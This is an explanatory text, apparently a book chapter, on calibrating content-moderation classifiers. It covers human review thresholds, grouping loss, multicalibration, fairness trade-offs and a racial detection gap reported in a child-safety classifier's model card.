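At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so misuse that both miss doesn't lower them.

Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, most of self-assessment's flags can be false positives if the stronger classifier flags few conversations. If the stronger classifier flags 100 of 100,000 conversations, self-assessment flags 78 of those 100 and about 999 of the others, so only about 7% of its flags match the stronger classifier's. If the stronger classifier flags 1,000 instead, 44% match. The human reviewers therefore need a way to decide what to read first, which the separate priority score provides.

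### Sending uncertain cases to people

Human review adds a third option to the cost rule. Suppose a miss costs 20, a false alarm costs 5 and a review costs 1, and that reviewers always get the answer right. If p is the chance that a message is harmful, letting it through costs 20p on average, which is less than a review when p is below 0.05. Blocking it costs 5(1 - p) on average, which is less than a review when p is above 0.8. The cheapest policy therefore sends messages between 0.05 and 0.8 to a person. If the filter's logits are twice too large, people see only the messages with a true chance of harm between about 0.19 and 0.67, and messages from 0.05 to 0.19 and from 0.67 to 0.8 wrongly skip review.

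In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Zefr, tested a rule of this kind on content moderation. They had language models answer yes/no questions about 1,680 texts from OpenAI's moderation dataset and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The models could also answer that the evidence or the policy's definition was inconclusive. A small second model then used the token probabilities, the language model's stated confidence and the two kinds of inconclusive answer to estimate the chance that each answer was right. If that chance was below a threshold, the case went to a person. The researchers left out step-by-step reasoning because, when they tried it, it inflated the models' confidence and harmed calibration.

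A review was estimated to cost 0.64 times as much as an undetected error, based on reviewers' pay and the customers a company would lose through errors. On the texts, with GPT-4o mini as the moderator, the combined model escalated 148 cases at a reported cost of $38, compared with 331 cases and $132 for the best rule based on a single signal. On the videos, the cost fell from $37 to $22 for GPT-4o mini but stayed at $36 for one of the Qwen models.

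These dollar figures make escalation look better than it is, because the cost formula counts the benefit of a caught error twice. In the study, letting all 135 of GPT-4o mini's errors through costs $127, or $0.94 each, so a review costs about $0.60. A caught error should add that $0.60 to the total, but the formula also subtracts $0.94, which turns the cost into a profit of $0.34. The published totals imply that about 95 of the 148 escalated answers were wrong and 40 errors still got through. Paying for 148 reviews and 40 errors comes to about $127, the same as never escalating anything. The single-signal rule comes to about $229 when corrected the same way, so the combined model still chooses cases much better.

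At these prices, a review pays for itself only if the answer has more than a 64% chance of being wrong, so a service with calibrated estimates should trust every answer that has at least a 36% chance of being right. Bachar and colleagues searched for the best threshold and usually found it near 0.5. Their threshold is higher because their formula rewards caught errors twice. They note that real costs vary with the severity of the content and the reviewer's expertise, while their formula treats every error as equally expensive.

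### When a person reads the score

Calibration helps reviewers only if it changes what they do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2026) showed non-experts a neural network's predictions about rain or loan approvals. Each participant saw either raw scores or scores recalibrated with isotonic regression, with or without a further correction based on prospect theory, a theory of how people misjudge probabilities. If people perceive 90% as 80%, the correction displays an event with an 80% chance as 90%. A control group saw predictions with random outcomes.

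Apart from the control, the versions did not differ significantly in how much participants said they trusted the model. Recalibration alone hardly changed how closely their decisions followed the scores, with a marginal rise for rain and a slight fall for loans. Recalibration plus the correction made decisions follow the scores significantly more closely in both. However, the correction deliberately miscalibrates the scores. People can also follow a model more closely without making better decisions, and neither of the study's two main measures captures decision quality.

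Experts often know things about a case that the model doesn't. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues on the *Statistical Modeling* blog that treating a calibrated probability as the truth is the best policy only for someone with no other information about the case. A moderator who can see that "I know where you live" followed a quarrel should not rely on the filter's 0.4 alone. If reviewers could add nothing to the score, the service could automate their decisions. Hullman also points out that doctors have to justify individual decisions, whereas calibration describes many predictions taken together.

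### What calibration on average hides

Even a perfect reliability diagram can hide groups with different risks, like the trash talk and the messages to strangers that shared a score of 0.75. Suppose 200 messages all score 0.5, half of them from a group in which 80% are harmful and half from a group in which 20% are. Then 100 of the 200 are harmful, so the point on the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal and the ECE is 0. But a service that treats messages with the same score alike must either flag all 200 or let them all through, and it gets 100 wrong either way. A filter that scored the groups 0.8 and 0.2 would get only 40 wrong at a threshold of 0.5.

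Grouping loss is the penalty for giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities. For the Brier score, it is the average squared distance between each case's true probability and the average true probability of all cases with the same score. Here every message's true probability is 0.3 away from the average of 0.5, so the grouping loss is 0.09. The filter has no calibration error, so its expected Brier score of 0.25 is the sum of the grouping loss and the 0.16 that would remain even if every message were scored with its true probability.

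Recalibration can't reduce the grouping loss, which is also hard to measure because nobody knows the true probabilities. A service can find a lower bound on it by taking messages with the same score, splitting them by something it knows, such as language or account age, and comparing the share of harmful messages in each group. Finding no difference proves little, because another split might show one. Averaging over time can also hide differences, and one commenter on Hullman's post notes that a weather forecast can be calibrated over a year but miscalibrated in December.

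Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that deals with some of this. It asks for calibration within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap, for example messages in Polish, messages from new accounts, and messages sent at night. A developer can approach it step by step:

1. Look for a group and a range of scores in which the share of yes labels differs from the average score by more than some tolerance.
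2. Shift the scores of those cases by the difference.
3. Repeat until no such group is left.

If the difference is 0.1, the shift lowers the average squared error of those cases by 0.1², or 0.01. The squared error can't fall below 0, so the process has to end. In the example, adding the two groups to the list would move their scores to 0.8 and 0.2.

The weak point of multicalibration is its list of groups. It guarantees nothing about groups left off the list, and each group needs enough labelled cases to estimate its share of yes labels reliably. Błasiok and colleagues proved that large networks with very low loss come close to multicalibration on their own, but under conditions that ordinary training may not meet. Hullman is unsure whether multicalibration is realistic in many settings where models make predictions about people.

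### Calibration within groups and equal error rates

Even a score that is perfectly calibrated in every group doesn't treat the groups alike in every respect. The argument about this began with COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, citing their higher rate of false alarms. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score was right about equally often for Black and white defendants.

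Both sides can be right. Suppose a filter gives only the scores 0.2 and 0.8 and flags every message that scores above 0.5. It is calibrated for two groups of users, and each group writes 600 messages.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages scored 0.8 | 300, of which 240 harmful | 100, of which 80 harmful |
| Messages scored 0.2 | 300, of which 60 harmful | 500, of which 100 harmful |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
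| Harmless messages flagged | 20% | 5% |
| Harmful messages missed | 20% | 56% |

Flags are correct 80% of the time in both groups, but a harmless message from group A is about four times as likely to be flagged as one from group B.

Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), showed that this follows from arithmetic. For every correct flag there are (1 - PPV)/PPV false ones, where PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right. With base rate p, a share p(1 - FNR) of all messages are correct flags, where FNR is the share of harmful messages that the filter misses. Dividing the false flags by the harmless messages gives the false-positive rate:

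FPR = p/(1 - p) × (1 - PPV)/PPV × (1 - FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Calibration within each group, equal average scores for the two groups' yes cases, and equal average scores for their no cases can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. In the table, harmless messages average 0.32 in group A and 0.23 in group B, and harmful ones average 0.68 and 0.47.

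Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, turned this into a budget. For any score that is calibrated overall, the miscalibration between groups and the differences in average score, weighted and added up, equal the Brier score times a measure of how differently the groups behave. That measure is group A's share of the harmful messages minus its share of the harmless ones, here 62.5% minus 41.7%. The filter's Brier score is 0.16, so the budget is 0.033. A service that corrects one kind of unfairness without making the filter more accurate only moves the budget to another kind, while halving the Brier score would halve the total. (The terms have signs, so unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other, and a small total isn't proof of fair treatment.)

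One of several replies that soften the impossibility result is that its criteria need not apply to the same thing. Elzayn and Goldin credit Reich and Vijaykumar with showing that a score can be calibrated for each group while the decisions based on it have equal error rates. Giving the groups different thresholds can bring their error rates closer. In a worked example with base rates of 50% and 30%, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lowers the second group's threshold to 0.30, which raises its false-positive rate to 26.9%, matching the first group's. By the cost rule, though, a threshold of 0.30 is right only if a miss is 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, so the service would be weighting the same mistakes differently for the two groups.

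Another reply is that a service can often come close to meeting several criteria together if it accepts small violations, and that more accurate models make this easier. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a study by Bell and colleagues of 18 real datasets, which found that the theory often overstates the conflict in practice. A third reply is that base rates may not be fixed, because people can change their behaviour in response to the rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models this and constructs rules that equalise both error rates and predictive value. These rules require the designer to control the stakes as well as the classification, which a moderation service can do only in part.

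According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), however, Stewart and colleagues showed that equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration. A service whose groups have different base rates therefore has to choose the criterion that matters for its purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal miss rates for a screening test that only triggers a second look, equal false-positive rates for decisions to detain people, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold.

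### A detection gap in a child-safety classifier

Developers of deployed safety classifiers seldom publish results by group. OpenAI (2026) did so on 16 November 2026, when it released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, along with a model card describing how it built and tested the classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report from the card that the main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues add that other makers publish no such cards, so nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better.

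The gap in detection doesn't show whether the classifier is calibrated. Its scores may be too low for images tagged as Black, which would make it miscalibrated for that group. But detection can also differ when every score is right, as in the table above, where the calibrated filter catches 80% of the harmful messages from group A and 44% of those from group B. Scores that are too low need correcting, but if the scores are accurate and seldom high, the classifier needs to separate the images better, perhaps with more varied training data.

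ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) adds that the card reports weaker results for images of the youngest children, and explains why the share of flags that are correct can differ greatly between a test set and live traffic. ROOST, which makes free moderation software and worked with OpenAI on the launch, expects safety teams to use the card to set thresholds and plan human review. Camille François, one of Rodriguez's co-authors, works at ROOST. Organisations that want the classifier must be able to review flagged images and report them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. To find out whether a score means the same thing for every group, OpenAI would have to compare scores with outcomes within each group, using harmless images as well as images of abuse.
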